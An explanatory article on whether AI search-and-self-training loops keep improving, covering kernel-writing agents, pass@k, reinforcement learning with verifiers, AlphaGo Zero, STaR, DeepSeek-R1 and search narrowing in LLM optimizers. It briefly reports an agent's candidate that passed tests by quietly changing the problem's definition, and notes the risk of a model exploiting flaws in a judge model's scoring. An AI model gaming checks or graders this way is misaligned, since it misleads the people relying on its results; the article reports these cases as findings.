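# Whether AI systems will keep searching for better solutions, and what a plateau in machine research would require

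## What does it mean for an AI system to search for solutions, and for its progress to stop?

In computing, search means producing possible solutions and testing them. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, trying sequences of moves and scoring the positions they lead to. AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) now search this way for computer programs, mathematical proofs and experimental designs. Such a system can attempt the same problem thousands of times, and its developers can train the next model on the attempts that worked. People disagree about whether the results will keep improving, partly because they use "progress" to mean improvement within one attempt at a problem, from one model to the next, or across a whole field of research.

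### One search from start to finish

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) left an AI agent to work alone on a single problem for 8.9 hours. An agent is a language model that can use tools, run the code it writes and act on the results. This one was Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its task was to write a faster kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The best earlier kernel in the comparison, from a programming contest, took 125.1 microseconds. The agent could run that kernel but not read its code, and its instructions contained no advice on how to make a kernel fast.

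| Hours into the run | Approach | Run time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Triton, a high-level language for such chips | 302 |
| 0.5 | Hand-written code with standard matrix instructions | 194.5 |
| 1.3 | Same | 165 |
| 3.8 | Same | 153.8 |
| After 4.2 | The chip's newest matrix units, first version | 235 |
| 6.2 | Same | 122 |
| 7.5 | Same | 101 |
| 8.5 | Same | 94.6 |

A candidate is a version that the agent wrote and tested. Many candidates are not in the table because they crashed or ran slower than the one before. A solution path, or route, is the idea that a group of candidates shares, and the table has three routes. The agent gave up on Triton after estimating that no Triton version would get below about 146 microseconds. It left its second route when measurements suggested that the chip's shared memory could not deliver data much faster.

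Whether two solutions take different routes is partly a matter of judgement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a route by how a solution represents the problem and by its key mechanism, ignoring notation and arithmetic. By this definition, solving an equation by algebra and solving it by trying every possible value are different routes, even if both give the same answer.

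The verifier is whatever determines whether a candidate succeeds. Here it had two parts, a clock and a correctness check. The agent built the correctness check by writing a slow, plain version of the calculation and comparing outputs. Verifiers can also be proof checkers, other AI models or people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes checks by code as fast, cheap and reproducible but liable to reject valid answers in an unexpected form, and human judgement as the most trustworthy but slow and expensive.

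A verifier can also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues retested the agent's kernels independently, all 12 from the main group of tasks passed, but only 22 of 26 from the others did. Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, describes a subtler case, in which agents were speeding up a program that finds neighbouring points in particle-physics data. One candidate cut the time from 360 to 260 milliseconds and passed the tests, but a later audit found that it had changed which points counted as neighbours. The repaired version took 268 milliseconds.

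A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory, a budget and a rule for when to stop. Chen and colleagues compared their bare setup with a specialised harness with built-in expert knowledge, using the same model in both. The specialised harness did slightly worse when there was one input size to optimise (1.12 against 1.18 times the speed of the reference programs), but clearly better when one run had to cover every input size (0.97 against 0.71). A search that stalls in one harness may therefore make progress in another.

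The budget is the amount of resources the search may use. *K-Search* (2026), which presents another system for writing kernels, counts one unit for each candidate that the system compiles and times. Other budgets are measured in hours or money.

### How attempts turn into training

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The model scores every token it knows, based on the prompt and everything written so far. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before the conversion, so the highest-scoring token is drawn nearly always at a low temperature and less often at a high one. Temperature therefore affects how diverse the model's attempts are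 during training, as *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) explains. At a temperature close to zero, a thousand attempts at the same problem would be nearly identical.

The standard measure of what repetition buys is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. It gives the example of three programming problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred attempts, success is almost certain on the first two and has a probability of about 39% on the third. To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones and calculated the share of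 all possible groups of *k* attempts that included a correct one. One of their models solved 37.7% of 164 problems with a single attempt and 77.5% within a hundred.

That second figure depends on having a verifier. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability under the model from the same hundred, the share fell to 44.5%. The best temperature also depended on *k*. For a smaller model, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because a larger set of attempts gains more from variety.

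Unlike repeated sampling, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model. In the procedure described in *ReSyn* (2026), the model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like those marked 1 more likely and the others less likely. This process repeats over many questions. The mark usually comes only at the end of an answer, so it is hard to tell which steps deserved credit. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this difficulty to the sparseness of the signal.

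RLVR also needs problems of the right difficulty. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because all its attempts get the same mark. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

In a self-training loop, a model attempts problems, the verifier accepts some of the attempts, and the next model trains on those. The cycle then repeats with the new model. The aim is for each model to solve problems that the previous one could not.

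### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau is a lasting period of little or no improvement despite continued effort. It can occur in a run, a training method or a field.

The usual graph of a run plots the best result so far against time. It looks like a staircase, and a plateau is a long flat step. Chen and colleagues graphed their kernel search this way. Because the line shows only records, it stayed flat at 153.8 microseconds when the agent produced its slower 235-microsecond version, even though that version began the approach that later won. The length of a flat step also doesn't predict whether another improvement will follow. In a second search from the same study, more than a dozen versions over 1.4 hours reduced the time only from about 1,320 to 1,278 microseconds. Then the agent found that two data transfers were competing for the same piece of memory, and separating them cut the time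 to 1,166 microseconds in one change.

Some plateaus have more mundane causes. One of Ju's agents stopped after 35 minutes because it had reached a spending cap. When a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first, because a broken test is the more likely explanation.

For a training method, the graph plots a test score against the computing power spent on training. The curve is often S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then nearly levelling off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes it with three numbers, one for the level at which the curve flattens and two for how efficiently it gets there. The paper illustrates how one training recipe can improve quickly and flatten early while another starts slowly and ends higher. A flat curve is therefore evidence about one recipe, and a different recipe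 might still reach a higher score. The curve may also flatten because of the problem set. Lambert argues that a model has nothing left to learn from its training problems once it solves all of them every time.

A graph of progress over several generations of models has one point per model. Chen and colleagues gave three Anthropic models the same instructions and the same 24-hour limit on 12 kernel tasks. The average speed relative to the reference programs was 0.51 with Opus 4.8, 0.67 with Opus 5 and 1.18 with Fable 5.1. The oldest model's final results therefore did not predict the newest model's. These figures cannot show that self-training caused the rise, since a developer may change the data, the size and much else between models.

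Progress in a field can be drawn as a graph, with years on the horizontal axis and some measure of what the field can do on the vertical axis. A plateau is where the line levels off and stays level while researchers, human or machine, keep working. The graph doesn't show effort, so a steady rise may have required doubling the resources each year, and a flat stretch may only mean that people lost interest. A measure with a maximum score can also produce a plateau. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, went from 40% to over 80% in one year. With less than 20 points left, the next year's gain had to be smaller, however much the models improved.

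### Slowing, stopping and being stuck

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort yields less than the one before, but the total can still grow without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2. The two sums are equal after two terms and still close after four (2.08 and 1.88), so a short record of shrinking gains can't show whether progress has a limit. Progress without a limit can still be too slow to be useful. The first sum, for example, needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

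A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists further away. The 153.8-microsecond kernel seems to be at or near one. The agent had tried overlapping tasks, sharing data and rescheduling work for little gain, and it had to go through a slower program to reach a faster one. The stall at 1,278 microseconds was not a local optimum, because a single change within the same approach ended it. That improvement was nearby but hard to find.

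A ceiling is a level that no further effort can pass. The kernel problem must have one, because a chip moves data at a finite speed and no program can finish in zero time. But the agent's estimated ceiling of 146 microseconds applied only to Triton, and the final program ran about 50 microseconds faster. Most reported limits likewise apply only to a particular approach, recipe or machine.

Failed attempts alone cannot establish a ceiling for a problem as a whole. That takes a mathematical proof or a physical limit that applies to every possible solution, tried or not. Refuting a supposed ceiling takes only one better solution. Ju restarted the particle-data search from the same saved program, and the new run tried a different series of ideas. It cut the time by 32.7%, compared with 25.7% in the first run. The comparison is loose, because the same starting program ran faster the second time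 and the new result is correct only for data as sparse as this experiment's. But the step that gave up generality saved less than 3 milliseconds, while postponing one lookup saved 43, so the first run probably ended while further gains were still possible.

### Cheap attempts and varied attempts

A common reason for expecting machines to keep searching is that they do not get tired. This is roughly right about cost, since the thousandth attempt need not cost more than the first and nobody has to be persuaded to make it, but budgets still run out. Ju's second run had a limit of five and a half hours but ended after 92 minutes, when it used up the subscription's session allowance.

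Searches also differ in variety, because a system can make many attempts while trying only a few ideas. Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to a language model that had not yet gone through RLVR and collected 16 answers to each. With help from another language model, they counted an average of 3.2 distinct routes per question. On one programming question, all 16 answers took the same route. A finer definition of "route" would raise these numbers, but the model would still have tried fewer ideas than it made attempts.

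The pass@k formula has the same gap. Repetition helps much only when *p* is large enough relative to the number of attempts. If the model would take a workable route once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Whether training on successes widens or narrows the range of routes the model takes is a further empirical question.

### The two positions

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to discuss the use of AI in AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups, and that new evidence may not settle their disagreement. The lack of an observed ceiling could mean that there is none, or that it has not yet begun to slow progress.

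One position is that improvement will continue because verifiers provide a dependable signal and each generation of models starts from what the last one found. On this view, a stall is usually a local optimum that a better model or a different approach will get past. In the version presented at the workshop, AI does a growing share of the research, which overcomes obstacles as it speeds up and produces systems far more capable than people.

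The other position is that improvement levels off. In the workshop's version, this happens while AI still falls short of people in at least some important areas. Some supporters expect systems to settle on the first method that works, or good ideas to become too rare to be worth the search. Others expect a shortage of something the search cannot produce, such as computing power, real-world data or a reliable way to check answers.

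## Why might a system trained on its own solutions keep improving?

In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen made the case for continued improvement in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online essay about o1 and o3, OpenAI models that write out long working before they answer. He thought the essay had missed much of the purpose of such models, which was to produce training data for their successors. Branwen wrote that every problem o1 solves "is now a training data point for an o3" (reposted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI could take a session that finally reached the right answer, cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version.

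Branwen also gave a reason why a developer would train a new model instead of running the old one for longer. According to the essay, each equal gain in o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, requires multiplying the computing power spent on answering by the same factor. Branwen expected this to become unaffordable quickly, but by then the search would have produced the data needed to train a better model, which could search more efficiently.

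He was less sure of this than the passage alone suggests. He was writing from outside OpenAI, trying to work out why its staff had become so optimistic. Until the method showed "real far transfer", meaning gains on problems very different from the training problems, he thought it might be a trick that raises test scores once before progress returns to its earlier pace. Later in the same discussion, he wrote that he expected the approach to level off because most subjects lack rules, like those of Go, that settle whether an answer is right.

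### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Given enough attempts, the model sometimes solves a problem that it usually fails.
2. A sound verifier picks out those successes.
3. Training on them raises the model's chance of solving the same problem again.
4. The improvement carries over to new problems, including some that used to be too hard.
5. There is a continuing supply of problems just out of the model's reach.

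If all five premises hold, the trained model can start again on harder problems, and so can the model after it. This is a reason to expect another round of improvement, but we can only learn how large it will be by measuring. For example, a loop whose gains halve every round satisfies all five premises, yet its performance never passes a fixed level.

### One round of the loop

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers to mathematics questions with the known correct answers, and ran the code written for programming contest problems against a set of tests.

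The training software then scored each answer relative to the other 15 answers to the same question:

score = (mark − average mark of the group) / standard deviation of the group's marks.

Training pushes the model more strongly toward a rare success than toward a routine one. Suppose each of 16 answers is marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong, ignoring a separate mark for layout, and is then scored by how many standard deviations its mark is from the group's average. If half the answers are right, each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it scores about 3.9 and the others about −0.26 each.

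Branwen's version also removes dead ends from solutions after verifying them and before training on them. Another model could do this by deleting the irrelevant parts. But he warned against being strict too early. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, and that attempt rambles, a developer who also demands a tidy proof may be left with no successes. He suggested letting the model solve problems any way it can, then going back to the easiest ones with stricter standards.

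DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its final answer and layout, so dead ends stayed in the solutions it trained on. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it went back more often to check a step or try another approach. This suggests a drawback to cleaning up solutions, since removing every wrong turn also removes the examples of recovering from one.

After training, the model attempts more questions. It now occasionally solves some that it used to fail every time, so those questions start to contribute to its training.

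### What more attempts can buy

Training a model on its own successes can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs to solve a problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, so that p = 0.001, the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If training on the successes raises p to 0.05, the model needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance, one-fiftieth as many as before.

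Needing fewer attempts matters most on harder problems. If the model solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts, it has about a 6% chance of solving it within 3,000 attempts. If training on other problems raised p by the same factor of 50 here, p would be 0.001 and that chance would rise to 95%. The developer would then probably have a new solution to train on. This assumes that the gain carries over in full, which is the strongest version of the fourth premise.

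If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0, no number of attempts helps, and a very small p is nearly as bad. At p = 0.001, a training run that makes only 16 attempts per question has a 1.6% chance of producing a success, and without one the model would learn nothing from the question.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Separate answers drawn from the same model with the same prompt are independent, even if they look alike. A lack of variety simply makes p low for problems that need an unusual route. Attempts stop being independent when they share something the system chose only once, such as an opening plan or a file of notes. Suppose one plan in ten is workable, an attempt that follows a workable plan succeeds with probability 0.01, and all other attempts fail. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001. If every attempt draws its own plan, the chance that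 at least one of a thousand succeeds is 63%, as before. If they all follow the same plan, that chance is about 10%, and running 3,000 attempts doesn't raise it.

Averages over a set of problems can mislead in a similar way. If half the problems have p = 0.002 and the other half p = 0, the average is again 0.001. The formula applied to that average predicts that 3,000 attempts at each problem will solve 95% of them, but they will solve about half.

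### How far earlier loops rose

Training a system on its own solutions predates reasoning language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called the method expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A slow search, the "expert", simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learned to predict the search's choices without running a search itself. The network then guided the next search towards promising moves, the improved search produced better examples, and a new network learned from those.

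Adding a trained network to the search won 97% of games against the search alone. The network made the search about half as fast, so a fair comparison is to give the original search twice the computing power, which won only 56%. The study's strongest support for compounding is that networks from later rounds, playing without any search, comfortably beat the long searches from early in training. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier tournament champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Its training curves had not levelled off when the experiment ended.

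Anthony and colleagues also explain that the new network can hardly outperform the search it copies. A round therefore brings little improvement if the search is barely better than the old network, or if the new network copies the search badly.

DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its openings also changed during training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner sequence, after 47 hours one that professionals often play, and later a previously unknown variation. The search added random noise to the network's move probabilities,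 which helped it try moves it would otherwise have neglected.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues measured its strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After 21 days it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human games in its training and had beaten top professionals 60–0. By the end it was 327 points ahead of Master (5,185 to 4,858) and beat it in 89 of 100 games. It was still improving in the second half of the run, but far more slowly than in the first half, when it went from random moves to beyond human level.

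The network without search rated only 3,055, so the search was still finding much better moves than the network could pick alone. A lack of better moves to copy is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown. The network's size may have limited how much it could learn from the search.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. They gave a language model, GPT-J, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. In the version that also used hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training. Without hints, the model learned to add numbers of a given length well only once it could handle numbers one digit shorter.

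The loop stalled when the model stopped solving new training questions, since failed questions gave it nothing to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues then showed the model the correct answers to the questions it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained it on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. With hints added, overall accuracy on addition reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. On a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On school mathematics problems, it rose from 3.1% to only 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. The training data for the 10.7% result covered less than 29% of the available problems, so the model was still learning nothing from most of them.

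GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start the loop even on addition. The everyday-knowledge test offered five possible answers, so a guess was right a fifth of the time and bad reasoning could get into the training data. Drawing more varied attempts made this worse, because more of them reached the right answer by faulty steps. Researchers still use STaR for comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's gains in accuracy often come with worse calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

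DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a much stronger model and improved much more. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. The score jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. The earlier limit had evidently been partly holding the model back.

DeepSeek then built a more polished model, R1, in several stages. The last stage of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gains in mathematics and programming to the large amount of earlier reasoning training. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's solutions, and they reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. One model's solutions can therefore improve another, but in this case a strong model was helping weaker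 ones. The argument for continued improvement depends on a successor surpassing the model that produced its training solutions.

### Why Go is an unusually good case

AlphaGo Zero is a striking example of a system that improved by training on its own games, but Go satisfies the premises in ways that most problems don't. Every finished game has a winner under the rules, even if both players move at random, so a system can start learning with no prior skill. A program writing random symbols would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

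The opponent also keeps the difficulty right. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half the time at every level of skill, well within the 20% to 80% success rate that many developers look for when choosing training questions. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how each round improved play slightly, which raised the quality of the games in the next round. A set of mathematics problems, by contrast, does not get harder as the model improves, so once the model can solve them, someone has to find or generate harder ones.

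One participant in the discussion of Branwen's comment thought this would limit the whole approach, because if people must write the questions and supply the answers, the model can train only on problems that people can already solve. The participant's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. If it were a thousand times harder than any problem people could supply answers for, this kind of training would never enable a model to solve it.

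The objection is strongest where a verifier compares answers with a key. A proof checker doesn't need a key because it tests whether each step follows from the ones before. It can do this even for a theorem that nobody has proved, but, as Branwen pointed out, it doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving. Go doesn't have this problem, since the only aim is to win.

Guo and colleagues describe a similar limit. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can judge effectively, however hard it is for humans, but they call extending this to tasks without a reliable check an open challenge. For writing, where such a check is hard to build, DeepSeek used human-labelled examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training against another model's judgement risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in that model's scoring.

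### Do the gains carry over?

AlphaGo Zero played the same game in training and in its matches, so we can learn little from its record about transfer to new kinds of problem. STaR is a modest example of transfer. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training, the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen, though the method of addition was the same.

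The DeepSeek study allows a broader comparison because Guo and colleagues tested an intermediate version of R1 before and after a round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese competition mathematics | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 57.5% | 63.5% |
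| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Preferred responses to general requests | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| Arena-Hard | Preferred responses to harder requests | 77.0% | 73.2% |

The largest gains in the table are in competition mathematics, where the questions most resemble the training material. Some of that gain made up for an earlier stage that had made the model's writing more readable but lowered its AIME score from 77.9%. Outside mathematics and programming the changes were small, and the Arena-Hard score fell. Software repair lies in between. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it because the tests take too long to run, and the finished R1 was not hugely better at it than DeepSeek's earlier general model.

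This is good evidence that the gains carry over to new problems of a familiar kind, but weak evidence for the far transfer Branwen wanted to see. It also comes from one training recipe in 2025. Later models have improved at a wider range of work (the three Anthropic models got better at writing kernels, for example), but their developers changed so much between versions that we can't attribute the improvement to the loop alone.

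In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. The result bears directly on how far such systems can get beyond problems with known answers, because no human-written proof existed.

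The Riemann hypothesis proof is a less clean test of the loop itself. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting and then led the search to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A person therefore supplied part of the direction. The proof also doesn't show how much Claude learned from its own verified solutions and how much from human mathematics. Mathematics has an exceptionally sound verifier, so the result leaves open whether the same training would bring comparable gains in work that no program can check.

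## Does a system go on looking once it has found a route that works?

Stopping at the first answer that works is often sensible. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon named this satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to be good enough, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon argued that people choose this way because they rarely know all their options and comparing them all would take too much effort. He also argued that the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

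### When it pays to stop

Satisficing leaves open how high the level should be. The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this for a searcher who faces several options of uncertain value, can pay to find out what any one of them is worth, and in the end keeps only the best. Each option has a reservation value *z*, which satisfies

cost of trying the option = expected value of max(*x* − *z*, 0),

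where *x* is what the option turns out to be worth. For a searcher who already holds something worth exactly *z*, trying the option costs as much as it gains on average. The best policy, as *A more general Pandora’s rule?* (2015) sets out, is to try options in descending order of *z* and stop once the best result so far exceeds the reservation value of everything untried.

Suppose an option is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and trying it deducts 0.02 from the searcher's payoff. The searcher should stop if it already holds a result worth more than *z*, where 0.1 × (1 − *z*) = 0.02, so *z* = 0.8. A searcher holding a result worth 0.7 should try the option, but one holding 0.9 should stop, because the average gain of 0.01 would be smaller than the deduction. If the deduction falls to 0.002, *z* rises to 0.98, so the searcher with 0.9 should continue, though one with 0.99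 should still stop. Smaller deductions raise the threshold for stopping, but it reaches 1 only if the deduction is zero.

The policy also favours long shots. Suppose a second option is certain to be worth 0.5 and also costs 0.02 to try. Its reservation value is 0.48, which is below the long shot's, so the long shot should be tried first even though it is worth a fifth as much on average. A searcher who already has the safe 0.5 should still try the long shot, because stopping gives up 0.03 on average.

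Unlike Weitzman's searcher, an AI system may not know the odds. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values remain the right guide for many searchers who learn the odds as they go, but a searcher can still start from a bad guess. If it puts the long shot's chance at 0.001 when the true figure is 0.1, it will judge even a cost of 0.002 too high and never make the attempt that would correct the guess. It also can't value a route it hasn't thought of.

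Weitzman's searcher also learns an option's full value from one trial. In engineering, a first attempt at a new route doesn't show how good the route can become. In Chen and colleagues' kernel search, the first version written for the chip's newest matrix units was much slower than the program the agent already had. An agent that judged the route by that result would have dropped the approach that later proved best.

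### Many candidates, few routes

Most harnesses for this kind of search prompt a model for candidates, score them, keep the best and include those in the next prompt, without calculating reservation values. Such a run can keep producing candidates until its budget runs out, long after it has stopped trying new routes.

Ran, Jia and colleagues measured how often this happens in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026). They call a route a "principle". In kernel writing, one principle is to pad the stored data so that a single large matrix multiplication can handle it. Another is to split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the partial results. Dozens of kernels that differ only in block size are candidates of the same principle.

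Ran and colleagues treat each new candidate as the outcome of two draws, first a principle and then a candidate that follows it:

P(candidate | history) = Σ P(candidate | principle, history) × P(principle | history),

with the sum running over all principles. In what they call principle-level collapse, the second factor has settled on a few principles and stopped moving. The first factor can still vary, so the log of the run may show a new program every minute.

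Their diagnosis rests on three conditions. The best result must fall well short of a reference solution that someone has achieved. The candidates that the harness keeps must draw on very few principles between them. And the best result must nearly stop improving with at least 30% of the budget left. A run that meets all three conditions gives "strong support" for collapse. Most runs that meet the first and only one of the others give "limited support". If the best result is close to the reference, the researchers don't diagnose collapse, since the search may have succeeded.

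To measure how few principles remain, they use an effective count, which gives little weight to principles that hardly ever appear. If π is the share of kept candidates that follow a given principle, then

effective count = exp(−Σ π ln π).

If 50 candidates are split evenly between two principles, the effective count of principles is 2. If 49 use one principle and only one uses the other, the effective count is about 1.1.

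The tests covered three kinds of problem. The kernels were for operations inside large language models. The molecules had to balance five properties, such as acting strongly on one protein and weakly on two others. In the network problem, the system chose five of the 217 members of a student residence whose average state would track the whole network's. There were 3.8 billion possible sets of five.

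| Problem and budget | How the researchers identified a principle | Reference solution | Large gap | Few principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, 200 candidates | How the program divides up the calculation | Expert-written library kernel | At least twice as slow | Effective count of 2 or less among the 10 fastest |
| Molecules, 5,000 | The molecule's core structure, or scaffold | Best molecule from 100 earlier runs, scoring 4.699 | Score below 4.3 | 3 or less among the best 50 |
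| Residence network, 10,850 | The pool of people the run keeps choosing from | Best set from a published study | At least twice the error | About 32 people or fewer among the best 50 sets |

Of the 161 runs with enough data to judge, 78.3% showed at least some evidence of collapse and 55.3% showed strong evidence. The second figure is more reliable because a stalled score alone can count as limited evidence.

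Most of the runs used a harness called ExLLM, which breeds new candidates from the best old ones and keeps written notes on what has worked. Ran and colleagues paired it with four main models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a small Qwen model. On the molecules, the effective number of scaffolds among the best 50 fell from about 40 early in the run to between 1.2 and 2.6 by the end, depending on the model. On the kernels, 64 of 80 runs finished with at most two effective routes and a program at least twice as slow as the expert's. In 48 of those 64, the stall came early enough to count as strong support. The number of strong cases varied widely by kernel, with 5 in 20 runs on one operation and 19 in 20 on another.

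For three of the four models, the ten fastest kernels nearly all used the same route, even though their code varied. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common, they differed from one another by 0.55 to 0.72 on average. A developer who checked only whether the system was still writing different programs would have missed this.

The search in these runs looks much like the mistake of judging an option by its first trial. When the first kernel on a new route beat the best so far, the run produced dozens more of that type. When it was slower, the run produced only a handful, and when it was much slower, the run often never returned to that route. The first kernel on the expert's route was almost always slower than the best so far. Ran and colleagues point out that this is an association, and some of the neglected routes may not have been worth pursuing.

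Narrowing can also be harmless. On a smaller network of 62 dolphins, where the researchers could check every possible set of four, the runs narrowed too, but each harness and model came within about 5% of the best possible error on average. On a simpler kernel, 24 of 25 runs ended with at most two effective routes, and all 25 produced programs more than twice as fast as the expert's. A low count may also overstate the narrowing, because the measure covers only the best candidates, and the ten fastest kernels will tend to share a route even if the search is still trying others. The diagnosis therefore also depends heavily on the gap and the long stall.

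### Adding variety and supplying a better idea

Ran and colleagues tried to counter narrowing in the molecule searches by making them more varied. They raised the temperature, had more proposals ignore earlier candidates, added searches of literature and databases, and had two models propose together. They also included MCCE, a harness that combines two models and trains one of them during the search. Across these 65 runs, 73.8% still showed support for collapse and 53.8% showed strong support.

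The average best score rose from 4.03 to 4.05 with more independent proposals, to 4.11 with web search and to 4.29 with MCCE. Nine runs reached 4.3, and only four passed 4.6. MCCE never met all three conditions, but its best molecules still shared very few scaffolds. Because the extra variety was there from the start, these runs test whether variety prevents collapse, not whether it could restart a search that is already stuck.

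Proposing more varied candidates may do little to make the best ones more varied. About 83% of the molecules proposed by GPT-4o, an older model, were distinct, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models, yet in each of its five runs the ten best molecules all shared a single scaffold. Training may have made the newer models more repetitive, but this comparison can't establish that.

Supplying a better idea helped some models but not others. Once the system had used 40% of its budget, the researchers told it which design principle lay behind the reference solutions, without showing it any of those solutions. DeepSeek's average score on the molecules rose from 4.00 to 4.70, equal to the best known, and Sonnet's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen did not improve. With the same hint from the start, GPT-5.4 rose to 4.26, while Qwen ended slightly below its score without any hint.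 DeepSeek could evidently build excellent molecules on a route it had not found for itself, but Qwen could not, at least in this harness.

For kernels, naming the expert's strategy from the start made the final programs slower on average, at 0.83 times the speed of matching runs without the hint. Results were better with a vaguer message, which warned only that the search might have settled too early and encouraged a fundamentally different approach. When the model got this warning from the start, 28 of 48 runs improved and 12 got worse, and the average speed rose by 17%. A plausible explanation is that the warning left the model free to choose a route it could implement well, whereas the named strategy was often too hard for it.

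All these figures depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose. One Sonnet run missed the limit of 3 effective scaffolds with a count of 3.01, and another run stalled with 29.5% of its budget left when the rule required 30%. The cut-offs also differ between problems, so the figures are not evidence that molecule searches collapse more than network searches.

A bigger difficulty is that the reference solutions prove something better existed, but not that a single run should have found it. The best known molecule came from 100 runs of ExLLM, the same harness that got stuck in most of the new runs. If each run has a 1% chance of finding such a molecule, a hundred runs will probably find it, but nearly every individual run will still seem like a failure by comparison. Several fresh starts may be a better use of a budget than one long search, at least where runs settle early.

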